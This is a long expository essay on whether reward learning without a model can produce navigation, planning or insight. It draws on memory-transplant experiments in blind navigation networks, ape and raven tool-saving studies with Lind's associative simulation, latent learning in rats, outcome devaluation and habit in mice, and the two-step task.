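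To find out what the memory contained, Wijmans and colleagues let one network reach the target, then copied its final memory into a second network. They placed the second network at the original start and gave it the same target. They had trained it to use memories of this kind, but in other buildings. The second network's path efficiency was 85.0%.

The memory accounts for only part of the rise from 62.9% to 85.0%, because the second network attempted only the runs that the first had completed, and on those runs the first network's efficiency works out at about 66%. The transplant improved efficiency by 13 percentage points over each of two fairer baselines, in which the second network received either an empty memory or one from an untrained network that the experimenters had moved along the same path. It helped just as much when the second network had to go from the target back to the start.

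Most of this gain came from leaving out detours. The second network sometimes crossed areas that the first had never visited, for example by cutting diagonally across a room. These shortcuts were small. On runs where the first network was inefficient, the second was on average only 0.32 metres from the nearest point on the first one's path, a little more than one step.

Wijmans and colleagues also trained a separate program to draw a floor plan from a network's memory. They scored each plan by dividing the area shared by the predicted and actual free space by the total area that either covered. The average was 32.5% with a trained network's memory and 12.5% with an untrained one's. Not all of the plan came from the memory, because the program had also learned what buildings usually look like and could add a parallel wall where it inferred a corridor.

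The drawings show that the memory encodes something about the layout, and the transplant shows that a network can use the memory to choose better routes. But the second network may have used only part of what the drawings reveal, such as a list of useful turning points.

Such a list would be less than a world model, which also has to predict what actions will do. In a further test, the experimenters cut off the second network's position signal, and it could still often complete routes of up to five metres using the transplanted memory and its own past actions. To do that, it probably had to work out where each move would leave it, although on the way back to the start it could make good progress at first by turning round and going forward.

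### The network that knew only one building

Wijmans and colleagues also trained a network with the same design in a single building, and repeated this in three different buildings. Each network reached every target in its own building by almost the shortest route, but never reached the target in a new building.

This network had memorised which way to go from each place in the training building. It could do this because its coordinates were fixed to the building, so a given pair of numbers always meant the same spot. The other network's coordinates started from a new point in every run, and it had to find the walls each time. Someone who saw only the training building would probably judge the first network the better navigator, since it took almost perfect routes while the other felt its way along walls.

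The experiment changed both the number of buildings and the coordinates, so it does not show how much each contributed to the failure. It does show that the same kind of network, trained with the same kind of reward, can learn either a general method or a set of routes, and that we cannot tell which it has learned from its performance in the training building. The failure doesn't prove that the network had no model of the training building, because a perfect map of one building would be useless in another. A theorem about systems that succeed at many goals is relevant to whether it had such a model, since the network could reach any target in that building.

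### Brooks and the world as its own model

Wijmans and colleagues had less success finding maps in networks with depth cameras. Floor plans from the trained network's memory scored slightly lower on the overlap measure than those from an untrained network's, 40.1% against 42.9%, but higher on a different measure of accuracy. They suggest that a network that can see may store less because it can fill in the details by looking.

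The roboticist Rodney Brooks had defended a more general version of this idea in *Intelligence without representation* (1991). He argued that explicit models get in the way of simple intelligent behaviour, and that it is better to use the world as its own model. His best-known wording, that the world is its own best model, comes from *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990). A robot that keeps checking its surroundings avoids the problem of a stored map going out of date.

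Brooks built his robots in layers, each of which connected sensors to actions. In one robot, the lowest layer used sonar to keep away from obstacles. A second layer chose a new random heading every ten seconds or so, and a third looked for distant places and steered towards them. The third layer could override the second, but the lowest layer kept working, so the robot explored without hitting things. It had no central map or plan.

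Another robot, Herbert, collected drinks cans from offices. When one part had lined the robot up with a can, the wheels stopped. A different part made the arm reach once the wheels had stopped turning. The parts did not send each other messages, and none of them represented a plan to stop and pick up the can, though an observer might think that Herbert had decided to do so.

Brooks and his colleagues designed these layers by hand, so the robots are evidence of what a system can do without a central model, not of what reward training produces. The robots also had far more sensors than the blind networks. Using the world as a model works only when the system can sense what matters when it has to act, and a blind network cannot check a wall that it hit three rooms ago. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh made a related objection in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* (1991), that many tasks depend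 on things not present to the senses. Brooks's laboratory also built a layered robot, Toto, that stored landmarks and used them to find its way back, so some tasks seem to call for a map even on this approach.

### Do insects need a model of themselves in space?

Insects have many senses and can move quickly through complicated surroundings. In *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness* (2016), the biologist Andrew Barron and the philosopher Colin Klein argue that moving this way requires a unified model. When a bee turns left, the image of the world moves right across its eyes. The bee has to distinguish this change from real movement around it, and combine what it sees and smells with its own position and needs. Barron and Klein think the insect brain does this by maintaining a model of the animal's moving body in space, much as they believe the midbrain does in vertebrates.

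A hungry nematode worm moves around more and follows the chemical signals it meets, while a hungry ant or bee can go back to a place where it found food before. Some evidence about how insects control movement comes from the jewel wasp, which injects venom into a cockroach's brain, including the central complex, a region involved in steering. The cockroach can still walk when the wasp leads it by an antenna, but it rarely sets off by itself. This fits the idea that the central complex helps to organise movement as a whole, though damage to a region that only starts walking would look similar.

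Insects may need less of a model than this suggests. Desert ants wander while they search for food, then go home by a nearly direct route. An ant that has gone 30 metres north and 40 metres east needs only the sum of those movements to know that its nest is 50 metres away to the south-west. It keeps this running total by combining a sense of direction from the sky with a measure of distance from its own steps. This sensory integration gives the ant an estimate of its position, but no information about what lies between it and the nest.

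Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge a controversy over whether ants and bees form maps. Holk Cruse and Rüdiger Wehner argued in *No need for a cognitive map* (2011) that separate memories of directions and landmarks can explain how insects navigate, even if no part of the brain combines those memories into one layout.

Most of the direct replies to Barron and Klein addressed their further claim that such a model gives insects a basic form of subjective experience. Brian Key and colleagues rejected this claim in *Insects cannot tell us anything about subjective experience or the origin of consciousness* (2016), and Shelley Adamo asked in the title of her reply whether consciousness had been "explained" or "redefined". Malte Schilling and Cruse proposed leaving experience aside and studying how animals use internal simulation to predict. That approach seems more useful here. Even if Barron and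 Klein are right about the model, evolution may have supplied most of it, and reward may adjust only what the insect does with it.

### What competence requires

Competence does not require several senses, since the oscillators had none and the blind network had one. Training reaches a limit when two situations give a learner the same signals but call for different actions. In the maze where a lamp is lit on exactly the days when the food is on the left, a learner that cannot see the lamp will choose correctly only half the time, however long it trains. Another sense can help a learner tell such situations apart, and so can memory. Memory allowed the blind network to combine many readings from its one sense and avoid repeating its detours. For that task, combining readings over time provided much of what one might have expected from sight or touch.

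Whether competence requires a model depends on how much the surroundings change. A fixed rhythm can be enough on a flat floor, and memorised routes can be enough in one building. In new buildings the blind network needed memory, which came to hold information about the layout, although nobody had built in a map or rewarded the network for making one. The wall-following rule also reached every target in those buildings without a map, but it took longer routes and had help from the experimenters. The results suggest that reward can favour a model when the layout keeps changing and the system cannot see, but they do not prove that navigation requires one.

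## Can learning without a model look like planning or insight?

An animal that takes a tool and uses it hours later seems to have foreseen the need for it. In the 1920s the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler suggested a way to test for such foresight. One room holds a reward, another holds the means of getting it, and the animal can enter the two rooms only at different times. Osvath and Persson (2013), in *Great apes can defer exchange*, describe his proposal and say that later experiments on foresight in apes have roughly followed it.

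### Apes that saved tools

Mulcahy and Call (2006), in *Apes save tools for future use*, tested bonobos and orangutans in this way. According to Live Science's *In the Tool Shed, Apes Plan Ahead*, five apes of each species learned to use a tool to get food from a device. The experimenters then blocked access to the device and let each ape choose from two suitable tools and six unsuitable ones. The ape went to a waiting room with whatever it had taken. An hour later it could return to the device, but it needed a suitable tool to get the food.

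The apes came back with a suitable tool and got the food in about 30% of trials. A quarter of the tools were suitable, but 25% is not quite the right comparison, because an ape could also fail by taking nothing or by leaving its tool in the waiting room. Mulcahy and Call found that the apes did better than a baseline. The apes varied a great deal. An orangutan called Dokana brought the right tool nearly every time, but when the wait was 14 hours, she brought it seven times and a bonobo called Kuno eight times, in about a dozen trials each.

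In another test the apes succeeded even though they could not see the device when they chose. *What can associative learning do for planning?* (2018), by the ethologist Johan Lind, describes the last and most important control. Apes that had not taken part in the earlier tests received food for bringing the tool back, without using it. If apes only learn that carrying a certain object leads to food, these apes should have learned to bring the tool too. They returned with it in about 2 of 16 trials, and Science News' *Mental Leap* reports that two of the four apes never brought it. Mulcahy and Call took the difference as evidence that the other apes had planned.

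### Ravens that chose tools and tokens

*Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (Kabadayi and Osvath, 2017) reported similar tests with five hand-raised ravens, four in each condition. In one condition the birds learned that a stone of the right size would open a box of food. In the other they learned, over 35 trials, to swap a bottle cap for food. Ravens do not usually use tools, and nobody has seen them barter in the wild, so an inherited skill is an unlikely explanation. The birds also had a chance to learn that certain other objects, the distractors, were useless.

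Later, in a different place, the experimenters offered each raven a tray holding the stone or cap and three distractors. The box, or the person who traded food for caps, appeared only after a wait. In two of the tests, the tray also held food, which the ravens always took when it was offered without the stone or cap. If they took the stone or cap instead, they could later use it to get food they liked better.

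| Wait | Food on the tray? | Trials in which ravens chose the stone | Trials in which ravens chose the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | No | 50 of 56 | 143 of 144 choices |
| 15 minutes | Yes | 31 of 42 | 41 of 56 |
| 17 hours | No | 17 of 18 | 24 of 24 |
| None | Yes | 42 of 42 | 56 of 56 |

Ravens that chose the right object did not always use it. After the first 15-minute waits, they used the stone in 43 of the 56 trials and exchanged 111 of the 143 caps.

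Kabadayi and Osvath give two reasons to think this was not habit. Each raven chose the right object on its first trial in each condition, eight first trials in all, before it had seen what that choice led to. The ravens were also more willing to give up the food on the tray when the better food was available without a wait. If a stone had a fixed value, they argue, the birds should have chosen it equally often whether or not they had to wait.

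### How a tool becomes worth taking

Lind tested whether a learner that forecasts nothing could produce these results. Like the value learner from the T-maze, his model stores a value for each action, but it also stores a value for each object or situation it meets. Something originally neutral can gain value because it comes before food. Psychologists call such a stimulus a conditioned reinforcer. In Lind's example, a rabbit that has often heard a click just before being fed will learn to do things that produce only the click.

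Suppose the learner meets situation S, performs an action, and ends up in situation S′. The model then makes two changes:

change in the action's value = rate × (inborn value of S′ + learned value of S′ − action's value)

change in the value of S = rate × (inborn value of S′ + learned value of S′ − value of S)

Food has an inborn value. A tool has none, so its value has to come from learning.

In a simplified version, the learning rate is 0.5, food is worth 1 and every learned value starts at 0. In each training run, the animal picks up the tool, uses it and gets food. Food comes directly after holding the tool, so the value of holding it rises as the value of a left turn did in the T-maze. Picking up the tool leads only to holding it, so the value of picking it up moves halfway towards the value of holding it at that moment.

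| Rewarded uses | Value of holding the tool | Value of picking it up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.5 |

A distractor never leads to food, so its values stay at 0. When the experimenter offers the tool and the distractor on a tray, the animal takes the tool because picking it up has a learned value of 0.5. The animal has no record that the box will come back, or of what the tool does to the box. A long wait need not matter, because animals can remember such values for a very long time. When the box reappears, the animal is holding the tool in front of it, and the learned value of using the tool there leads the animal to use it.

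This explains how the ravens could have chosen correctly on their first trials. They had never faced the delay, but they had already learned what to do with the stone and the cap.

Lind's result depends on the learned value of holding the tool. In a second version, Lind removed the learned values of objects and kept only the values of actions. Picking up a tool never became attractive because no food comes immediately afterward, and the simulated ravens increasingly took the food on the tray instead. A test that rules out only this version of associative learning would therefore not rule out Lind's main version.

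The chance that Lind's learner takes an option is proportional to e raised to the power of that option's value, so it doesn't always take the option with the highest value. If the tray holds a tool and three distractors, and each distractor has a value of 0, the learner has a 35% chance of taking the tool when the tool's value is 0.5 and a 95% chance when it is 4. Rewarded practice raises the tool's value, so more of it should make an animal look like a more reliable planner.

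### How closely the simulation matched

Lind put 500 simulated animals through the training and tests of each study. They preferred the right objects to the distractors and reproduced the ravens' overall advantage over the apes, which Lind attributes to training. The ravens had practised more, especially with the caps, and had learned before the tests that the distractors were useless, which the apes had no chance to do. The simulated ravens also did worse when there was food on the tray and they had to wait, but did almost perfectly when there was no wait.

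The simulation matched the real ravens less well in several places. The simulated ravens chose the stone less often than the real ones did. Lind suggests that the real birds had useful experience with people and objects that his simulation left out. With caps, the simulated birds almost never took the food on the tray. Lind says the real ravens didn't either, but in Kabadayi and Osvath's results they took it in 15 of 56 trials when they had to wait.

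The simulation matched real apes least well in the test where they received food for returning a tool they had not used. The simulated apes returned it more often than the real ones. This mismatch matters because Mulcahy and Call designed the test to rule out learning, though very few apes took part and the link between tool and food may have been unclear to them. Lind says that a larger penalty for carrying the tool would reduce the gap.

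When there was no wait, the ravens scored perfectly, which Lind attributes to the right choice now leading to food immediately every time. But the ravens were right on all seven first trials of that test, before they had received any of these quicker rewards. If they had still been choosing at the rates they showed with a 15-minute wait, they would have got all seven right about 12% of the time, so this is only weak evidence against Lind. They had also had more rewarded practice by then and had just walked past the box or the person, which may have helped them choose correctly.

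Lind concludes that nobody can rule out associative learning as a complete explanation of the two studies' results. His university's announcement was titled *Great apes and ravens plan without thinking*, which is a much stronger claim. A simulation can show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce the behaviour, but not that apes and ravens use it.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "planning". Lind quotes Osvath and Kabadayi's 2018 reply to critics, which defines flexible planning as making decisions about a future beyond the reach of the senses, in an area where the animal has no inborn predisposition. Lind's learner satisfies this definition. Anyone who thinks planning requires a forecast needs a definition that mentions how the animal reaches its decision.

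### Pigeons and the box problem

Some of Köhler's chimpanzees moved a box under a banana that hung out of reach, then climbed up to get it. The solution sometimes came suddenly after a period of failure, and Köhler described it as insight. In *"Insight" in the pigeon*, Robert Epstein and colleagues (1984) trained pigeons separately on the parts of the problem, then gave them a small version of the whole.

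The birds learned to push a box towards a green spot, which the experimenters put in different places. In other sessions, they learned to climb on a box already under a toy banana and peck the banana for food. They also learned that jumping or flying at the banana did not work. The experimenters never rewarded them for pushing the box towards the banana.

In the test, the banana hung out of reach, the box stood somewhere else and there was no green spot. The trained pigeons turned back and forth between the box and the banana, as if puzzled. Then they pushed the box towards the banana, stopped when it was underneath, climbed up and pecked.

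Epstein and his colleagues attribute this to the birds' training. The pigeons had learned to push the box towards the green spot, and this carried over to pushing it towards the banana. Once the box was under the banana, each pigeon was in the situation in which it had learned to climb, so it climbed. Each action set up the next, so no pigeon had to imagine the whole sequence.

Results from pigeons that had not learned one part of the task support this account to some extent. Pigeons that had learned to climb and peck, but not to push, did not solve the problem. This proves little, because an animal that plans also needs to know what its actions can do. Others had learned to push the box, but not towards a target, and they pushed it around aimlessly. This result is more informative, because they had some experience of how pushing moves a box yet did not use it to bring the box to the banana.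 They may have lacked the skill to steer it, though.

The experiment shows that a sudden solution is not enough to establish insight, especially when nobody knows the animal's history. It doesn't show that Köhler's chimpanzees solved the problem in the same way. The explanation of why the pigeons pushed towards the banana also came after they had done so. The banana differs from a green spot in many ways, and a theory of transfer would be more convincing if it predicted which new targets a pigeon would push towards.

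### Is the associative explanation simpler?

People who prefer the associative explanation often appeal to Morgan's canon, a rule that the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan published in 1894. Under this rule, we should not explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain it. The canon seems to favour Lind's explanation of the ravens' behaviour. But using it this way assumes that we can rank the two explanations, and the lower one is not necessarily the simpler one.

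Lind's learning rules are short, with two equations for learning and one for choosing. But to apply them to ravens, he also had to assume how much each food was worth, what the birds valued at the start and how many times they had found the distractors useless. A planner can be simple too. The map learner from the T-maze calculates more than the value learner when it chooses, but it needs less retraining. Which learner is simpler depends on whether one counts stored facts, calculations or training.

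Morgan later added that his canon does not rule out explaining behaviour by a higher faculty if there is independent evidence that the animal has it. If other experiments show that ravens predict the results of their actions, we can explain a raven's choice of tool by that ability without assuming any new one. The canon is therefore most useful when we know nothing else about the animal.

Lind argues that formal learning models are easier to test than verbal accounts of higher cognition, because researchers can run them through an experiment and see whether they fail. This is a better argument for them than simplicity, and a reason to write down both explanations precisely. Lind did not run a planning model through the same trials, so we can't tell from his results which kind of model fits better. A planner that always preferred the better food would have taken the stone in every trial, so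 it would need a further assumption, such as impatience, to match the ravens' 74% when they had to wait.

He also cites programs that beat people at Go and chess as evidence of the power of associative learning. Those programs learned values from reward, but they also used the rules of the game to search ahead through possible moves, which is planning with a model. Even a program without a built-in model may learn to plan, as researchers found when they examined the internals of one trained on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

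Lind used the same learning rate and choice rule for both species, and he doesn't report adjusting them to match the animals' results. That makes the broad agreement more impressive. But he knew both sets of results when he built the simulation, and its output depends heavily on some of the values he chose. He set the better food at 6 and the food on the tray at 2. If a stone had acquired the full value of 6 and the only alternative was the food on the tray, his choice rule would select the stone 98% of the time. If the food on the tray were worth 5, the figure would be 73%, very close to the ravens' rate when they had to wait. Kabadayi and Osvath did not measure how much more the birds liked one food than the other, so we can't say which value is right.

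A higher penalty for carrying would make the simulated apes behave more like the real ones, but if the penalty were raised for that purpose, the match wouldn't count as a successful prediction. A fairer test of Lind's explanation would be to train apes and ravens equally. If the difference between the species comes from training, it should then shrink.

### Replies from those who defend planning

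Defenders of planning have their own evidence that animals do not simply collect whatever has earned them the most food. Osvath and Persson cite a 2008 experiment by Dufour and Sterck in which chimpanzees had repeatedly exchanged an object for food. They did not save that object for an exchange an hour later, although they succeeded in a similar task with tools. If only the object's value mattered, they should have taken it.

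Osvath and Persson then trained two chimpanzees and two orangutans to exchange a strip of metal for banana. The apes needed 5 to 14 trials to learn this, and the experiments showed that both species could save the metal for a later exchange. The earlier chimpanzees' failure is a problem both for a simple associative explanation and for the view that chimpanzees plan across many kinds of task. Osvath and Persson suggest that the way the experimenters offered the objects, or the social side of the exchange, made the task harder, and Lind could give the same explanation.

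They also acknowledge that extensive training on the object to be exchanged is traditionally incompatible with a test of planning, because associative learning could then explain the result. This applies to the ravens' 35 trials with bottle caps. In *Parallel overinterpretation of behavior of apes and corvids* (2018), Robert Hampton concludes that the raven study does not demonstrate planning and asks for experiments that explicitly test the alternatives.

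In food-storage experiments, scrub jays, which like ravens belong to the crow family, preferred to store food where they had learned that there would be no breakfast the next morning. Lind's model doesn't cover these experiments, because it includes neither changing hunger nor an inherited tendency to store food. But *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* (2025) notes that the result did not replicate in Canada jays. *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds* (2023) puts the procedures of 28 published experiments into a formal language so that researchers can run models through them. In late 2025, *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?* described continuing disagreement over whether animals can mentally represent the future at all.

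### When the most valuable tool is the wrong one

The two explanations predict different choices when several tools have earned food but only one will work next. An animal guided by a single value for each tool should keep choosing the one with the highest value, while an animal that anticipates the task should switch tools when the task changes.

*New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which children saw a problem and later chose between two objects that both had a high value. Children under five chose at chance, although they could remember the problem. Choosing the one valuable tool among useless objects is therefore weak evidence of foresight, even in people.

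Boeckle and colleagues, who included researchers from both sides of the dispute, designed a harder test for crows and registered it in advance. The crows first learned to use a stick with a tube, a stone with a platform and a hook with a food dispenser. They then practised a fixed sequence in which they saw the tube for one minute, waited five minutes in another compartment, chose one of five objects and got access to the tube ten minutes later. The stick was the useful tool throughout this practice, so it had the strongest recent connection with food.

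In the test, the experimenters showed the crow either the platform or the dispenser, and it had to ignore the stick and choose the stone or the hook, depending on which it had seen. Guessing would give 2 correct choices out of 10. Of the four crows that completed the training, one got 9 right, two got 7 and one got 3. The three successful crows could not have been relying on one fixed value for each tool.

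Saturn, the crow that got only 3 right, had solved all 20 trials of a different problem in *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems* (2019), which interprets this as planning. If both experiments measure planning, Saturn's ability to plan did not transfer well from one to the other.

Boeckle and colleagues consider associative learning unlikely, but they don't completely rule it out. The crows may have learned values for pairs, such as "stone after seeing the platform" and "hook after seeing the dispenser", since each pair had led to food during training. A crow that remembered for five minutes which device it had seen could then choose correctly without a model of what comes next. Its state would only need to include a memory of the recent past, as the blind navigation network's did.

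To test for this, Boeckle and colleagues suggest removing or destroying the device in front of the crow before it chooses. A crow that has only learned to take the stone after seeing the platform should still take it, but a crow that expects to need the stone later should take the piece of apple on the tray, since the stone no longer has a use.

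## Which tests separate a habit from the use of a model?

A *habit* is an action that a situation triggers because the action earned a reward there before, whatever the outcome is worth now. In most tests for habit, the experimenter changes something about the animal's surroundings, lets the animal find out about the change away from the point of choice, and then records what it chooses next. For example, destroying a device before a crow chooses its tool would change what the tool is worth without giving the crow any new practice at choosing. An animal acting from habit should carry on as before, while an animal that uses a model can work out that another choice has become better.

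### Learning a maze before it contains food

The earliest of these tests added a reward partway through training. In 1929 the psychologist Hugh Blodgett ran hungry rats once a day through a maze with six choice points. One group found food at the end of the maze from the first day, another from the third day and another from the seventh. Before the two later groups found food there, they ate only in their home cages and made more errors than the first group. Soon after they first found food in the maze, their errors dropped sharply.

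Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik published a larger version in 1930, with 14 choice points. Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, a textbook figure based on their data, covers 17 days. Rats that found food every day made steadily fewer errors, while rats that never found any improved only a little. A third group found food only from day 11 onwards. This group did as well on day 12 as the rats that had found food every day, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, and Ormrod (2008) notes that it overtook them.

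The value learner from the T-maze could not improve that fast. If it passes value back by one choice per run, as Lind's simulated animals did, the food on day 11 would raise the value of only the last correct turn. A rat that guesses at 14 two-way choices makes seven errors on average, and fixing one choice would reduce that to six and a half. A learner with a map already has a record of where each turn leads, so after one meal at the end of the maze it can use the whole route the next day. Psychologists call this *latent learning*, because the rats' behaviour did not fully show what they had learned until they had a reason to use it.

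But the unrewarded rats had improved somewhat before there was any food, as Ormrod also points out, so something was already favouring the correct turns. *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning* (Philip Jensen, 1957) describes how Paul Meehl and Kenneth MacCorquodale used this fact to explain the rats' behaviour without a map. They drew on the psychologist Clark Hull's idea that the chance of an action depends on both the strength of the habit and the strength of the animal's drive, such as hunger (Goodman, 2021, *Place vs. Response Learning*). They proposed that finding food makes the maze itself arouse a drive for food, which multiplies a small existing preference for the correct turns into a large one.

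An example with invented numbers shows how well this could work. Suppose that after ten days without food in the maze, a rat's habit strength is 0.6 for the correct turn and 0.4 for the wrong one, and that food then raises its drive from 1 to 10. The gap between the two strengths, multiplied by drive, grows from 0.2 to 2. Under the choice rule in Lind's simulations, the rat's chance of turning correctly would rise from 55% to 88%. Over 14 choices a day, its errors would fall from about 6.3 to 1.7, although it had learned nothing about where any turn leads.

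Philip Jensen tested what rats learn from exploring a maze without reward. He let rats explore for six hours over two days, then put food in the maze and compared them with rats that had spent the same time in a smaller maze. The explorers did better when the maze had dead ends. They did no better when the dead ends had been blocked off during exploration, leaving only the correct path, or when the maze was a network of hexagons with no dead ends. He concluded that rats mainly learn to avoid dead ends, where they are confined with nothing new to respond to.

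These results count against the view that exploring a maze always gives a rat a map it will use, but they are weaker evidence that the rats had no map. The first two experiments used only 21 rats each, too few to rule out a modest benefit, and in a network with many routes to the food even a good map might not save much walking. Robert Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and counted it as an error to claim that behavioural theories could not explain latent learning. Jensen seems right, because latent learning rules out the simplest value learner but not a learner with weak habits and a variable drive.

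Researchers also trained rats either to go to a particular place or to make a particular turn, to see which came more naturally. Goodman reports that Tolman's rats were faster to learn the place, but later experiments found that which was faster depended on the amount of training, what the rats could see and other conditions. Since rats can evidently learn both, experimenters needed a test that could show which was controlling an action at a given time.

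### Making the reward worthless

The usual test is outcome devaluation. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them a second kind for free. They then paired one kind with a drug that causes nausea, so that some rats avoided the pellets they had earned and others avoided the free ones. When the rats could next press the lever, which no longer delivered pellets, those that avoided the earned kind pressed less than those that avoided the free kind. Illness alone could not explain the difference, because both groups had been ill.

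The test must be run without pellets. If the lever still delivered food, a value learner would get a bad pellet, lower the value of pressing and soon behave like a learner with a model, as it did after one run in the T-maze. Without pellets, it cannot learn during the test that pressing leads to something bad. It will press less as its presses go unrewarded, but equally so in both groups. A difference between the groups must therefore come from what the rats remembered from before the test about which pellet the lever produced. Lind's learner, which reproduced much of the ravens' behaviour, would fail this test for the same reason as the value learner.

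An animal might also press less because its appetite has fallen in general. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits* describes a control in which the animal learns to press one lever for one flavour and a second lever for another. After the experimenter devalues one flavour, an animal with less appetite should press both levers less, while an animal that knows what each lever produces should prefer the lever for the other flavour.

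A rat can pass this test with a very simple model. It needs only a link from pressing to a particular pellet and a way to look up what that pellet is now worth. It doesn't have to chain several such links together, as it would to plan a route.

### How practice turns an action into a habit

Adams reported in 1982 that the result depends on practice. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after devaluation, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing. Smith and Graybiel (2014) say in *Investigating habits* that researchers treat this persistence as a defining mark of habit.

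They add that an animal can form a habit without long training if rewards depend more on time than on effort. Suppose a new reward becomes available every 30 seconds on average, and the next press collects it. A rat that presses 10 times a minute earns about 1.8 rewards a minute, and one that presses 60 times a minute earns just under 2. If every fifteenth press earned a reward instead, the slow rat would get about 0.7 rewards a minute and the fast one 4. The first schedule gives a rat much less chance to notice that its rewards depend on what it does.

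Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, tested the effect of practice in mice whose heads they held still. Holding the head still would let researchers later record from the same brain cells for days. The mice pressed a lever for drops of a chocolate or vanilla drink. After the same early stages, some mice had two days on a schedule like the one above, with a reward available every 30 seconds on average, and the others had seven days.

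Before each test, a mouse could drink as much as it wanted for 45 minutes. On one day it drank the flavour it had worked for, and on another day it drank the other flavour, to control for simply being full. It then had ten minutes with the lever, during which pressing earned no rewards. The mice with two days of training pressed much less after drinking the flavour they had worked for, while the mice with seven days pressed about equally after either. The effect of the drink also differed clearly between the groups, which matters because a missing difference in one group of a 27-mouse experiment would be weak evidence alone.

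Manusky and colleagues also ran the tests on 39 mice and silenced the dorsolateral striatum in some of them. Earlier work had linked this brain region to habits. The 27 mice above included comparison mice from this group, so the two sets of results are not fully independent. Overtrained mice with the region silenced pressed less after drinking their own flavour, as mice with little training did. They had no new chance to learn what the lever produced, so they must have kept that knowledge through the overtraining. The knowledge was encoded, but their pressing did not depend on it while the region was working normally.

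So when an animal fails a devaluation test, the failure shows only that it did not use a model of the outcome for that action at that time. The animal may still have one, and without the brain intervention, the test could not have distinguished an unused model from a missing one. Practice also doesn't always have the same effect. In five experiments that Sanne de Wit and colleagues published in 2018, longer training did not make people less sensitive to devaluation.

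### Removing the link between action and reward

In other tests, the food keeps its value but no longer depends on the action, a change psychologists call *contingency degradation*. Suppose a rat has a 5% chance of a pellet in each second that it presses and no chance otherwise. The experimenter then adds a 5% chance in each second that it does not press. Food follows pressing as often as before, so a habit formed from that pairing should persist. An animal that compares what happens with and without pressing should stop, since pressing now gains it nothing.

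Manusky and colleagues used a harsher version called omission. A drink arrived every 20 seconds without any action, but each press restarted the wait. The overtrained mice pressed more than the others over an hour and so received fewer drinks. They also pressed more the next day in a test without rewards.

These results fit the devaluation results, but they are less direct evidence about models because the mice could learn from rewards during the hour. A value learner that stores one number for pressing and another for waiting would eventually stop pressing, because waiting is rewarded. An animal that slows its pressing in such a test may have worked out the new rule or may just have a high learning rate.

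### When does an action show belief and desire?

In *The intentionality of animal action* (1990), Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson used tests of these two kinds to judge whether an action comes from a belief and a desire. They proposed that the action must meet two criteria. To meet the belief criterion, it must depend on the animal's knowledge of what the action causes, so the animal should stop when the action no longer brings the outcome. To meet the desire criterion, it must depend on how much the animal values the outcome, so the animal should stop when it no longer wants the outcome. The briefly trained mice seem to meet both criteria, and the overtrained mice seem to meet neither.

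Heyes and Dickinson discuss an experiment in which Wayne Hershberger put chicks near a food bowl that moved away twice as fast as they ran towards it. If a chick ran away from the bowl, the bowl followed and caught up. The chicks kept running towards the food and did not learn to run away from it. This suggests that the sight of food makes chicks approach, even when approaching doesn't get them the food. Yet anyone who watched a chick run to an ordinary bowl would probably say that it believed running would get it to the food.

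A rat may also fail the desire criterion without acting from habit. If it was trained to press a lever for food while hungry, it may press just as much when full, unless it has eaten that food when full before. On Dickinson's account, the rat must learn by experience how good the food is in its new condition. A rat that keeps pressing may therefore be acting on an outdated desire, so experimenters usually let the animal taste the devalued food before the test.

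Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected in 1995 that Heyes and Dickinson relied too much on laboratory tests and had misread some of the results. An animal that fails a test may hold a belief but be slow to revise it. Food does not normally run away from chicks, and a person whose steps suddenly carried them backwards might also take a while to adapt. Heyes and Dickinson could answer that if nothing would ever change the chick's action, saying that it acts on a belief explains no more than saying that it approaches food by reflex.

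Others may think the criteria are too weak. The map learner in the T-maze would meet both with a record of only two turns. People usually expect beliefs to combine, so that someone who knows the way to the kitchen and learns that the food has moved there can go at once. Heyes and Dickinson's tests concern a single link between an action and its outcome. Passing them is good evidence that an animal has and uses that link. What else a belief requires is a question about the meaning of the word "belief".

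### The two-step task

A devaluation test yields only a few minutes of useful behaviour, because the animal soon changes how it acts when rewards are missing. In 2011 Nathaniel Daw and colleagues published a task for people that tests for a model on every trial. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2016) describes its design. The participant first chooses between two options, A and B. A leads to situation X 70% of the time and to situation Y 30% of the time. For B, these odds are reversed. In X or Y the participant makes a second choice, which may win money. The chances of winning change slowly, so the participant has to keep learning.

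Suppose the participant chooses A, reaches Y by the rare route, and wins. A value learner credits A, because a reward followed it, and chooses A again. A learner with a model credits Y and switches to B, because B usually leads to Y.

The calculation is short if X and Y each have only one option. Start every value at 0.5 and use a learning rate of 0.5, so that a win raises a value to 0.75 and a loss lowers it to 0.25. After the win in Y, the map learner calculates:

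value of A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

value of B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

| What followed choice A | Value learner's values for A and B | Next choice | Map learner's values for A and B | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (common), win | 0.75 and 0.5 | A | 0.675 and 0.575 | A |
| X (common), loss | 0.25 and 0.5 | B | 0.325 and 0.425 | B |
| Y (rare), win | 0.75 and 0.5 | A | 0.575 and 0.675 | B |
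| Y (rare), loss | 0.25 and 0.5 | B | 0.425 and 0.325 | A |

The two learners behave differently only after rare transitions. Experimenters therefore count how often people repeat their first choice in each of the four cases. People usually show a mixture of the two patterns. A win makes them more likely to repeat a choice overall, as with the value learner, but this effect is weaker or reversed after a rare transition, as with the map learner.

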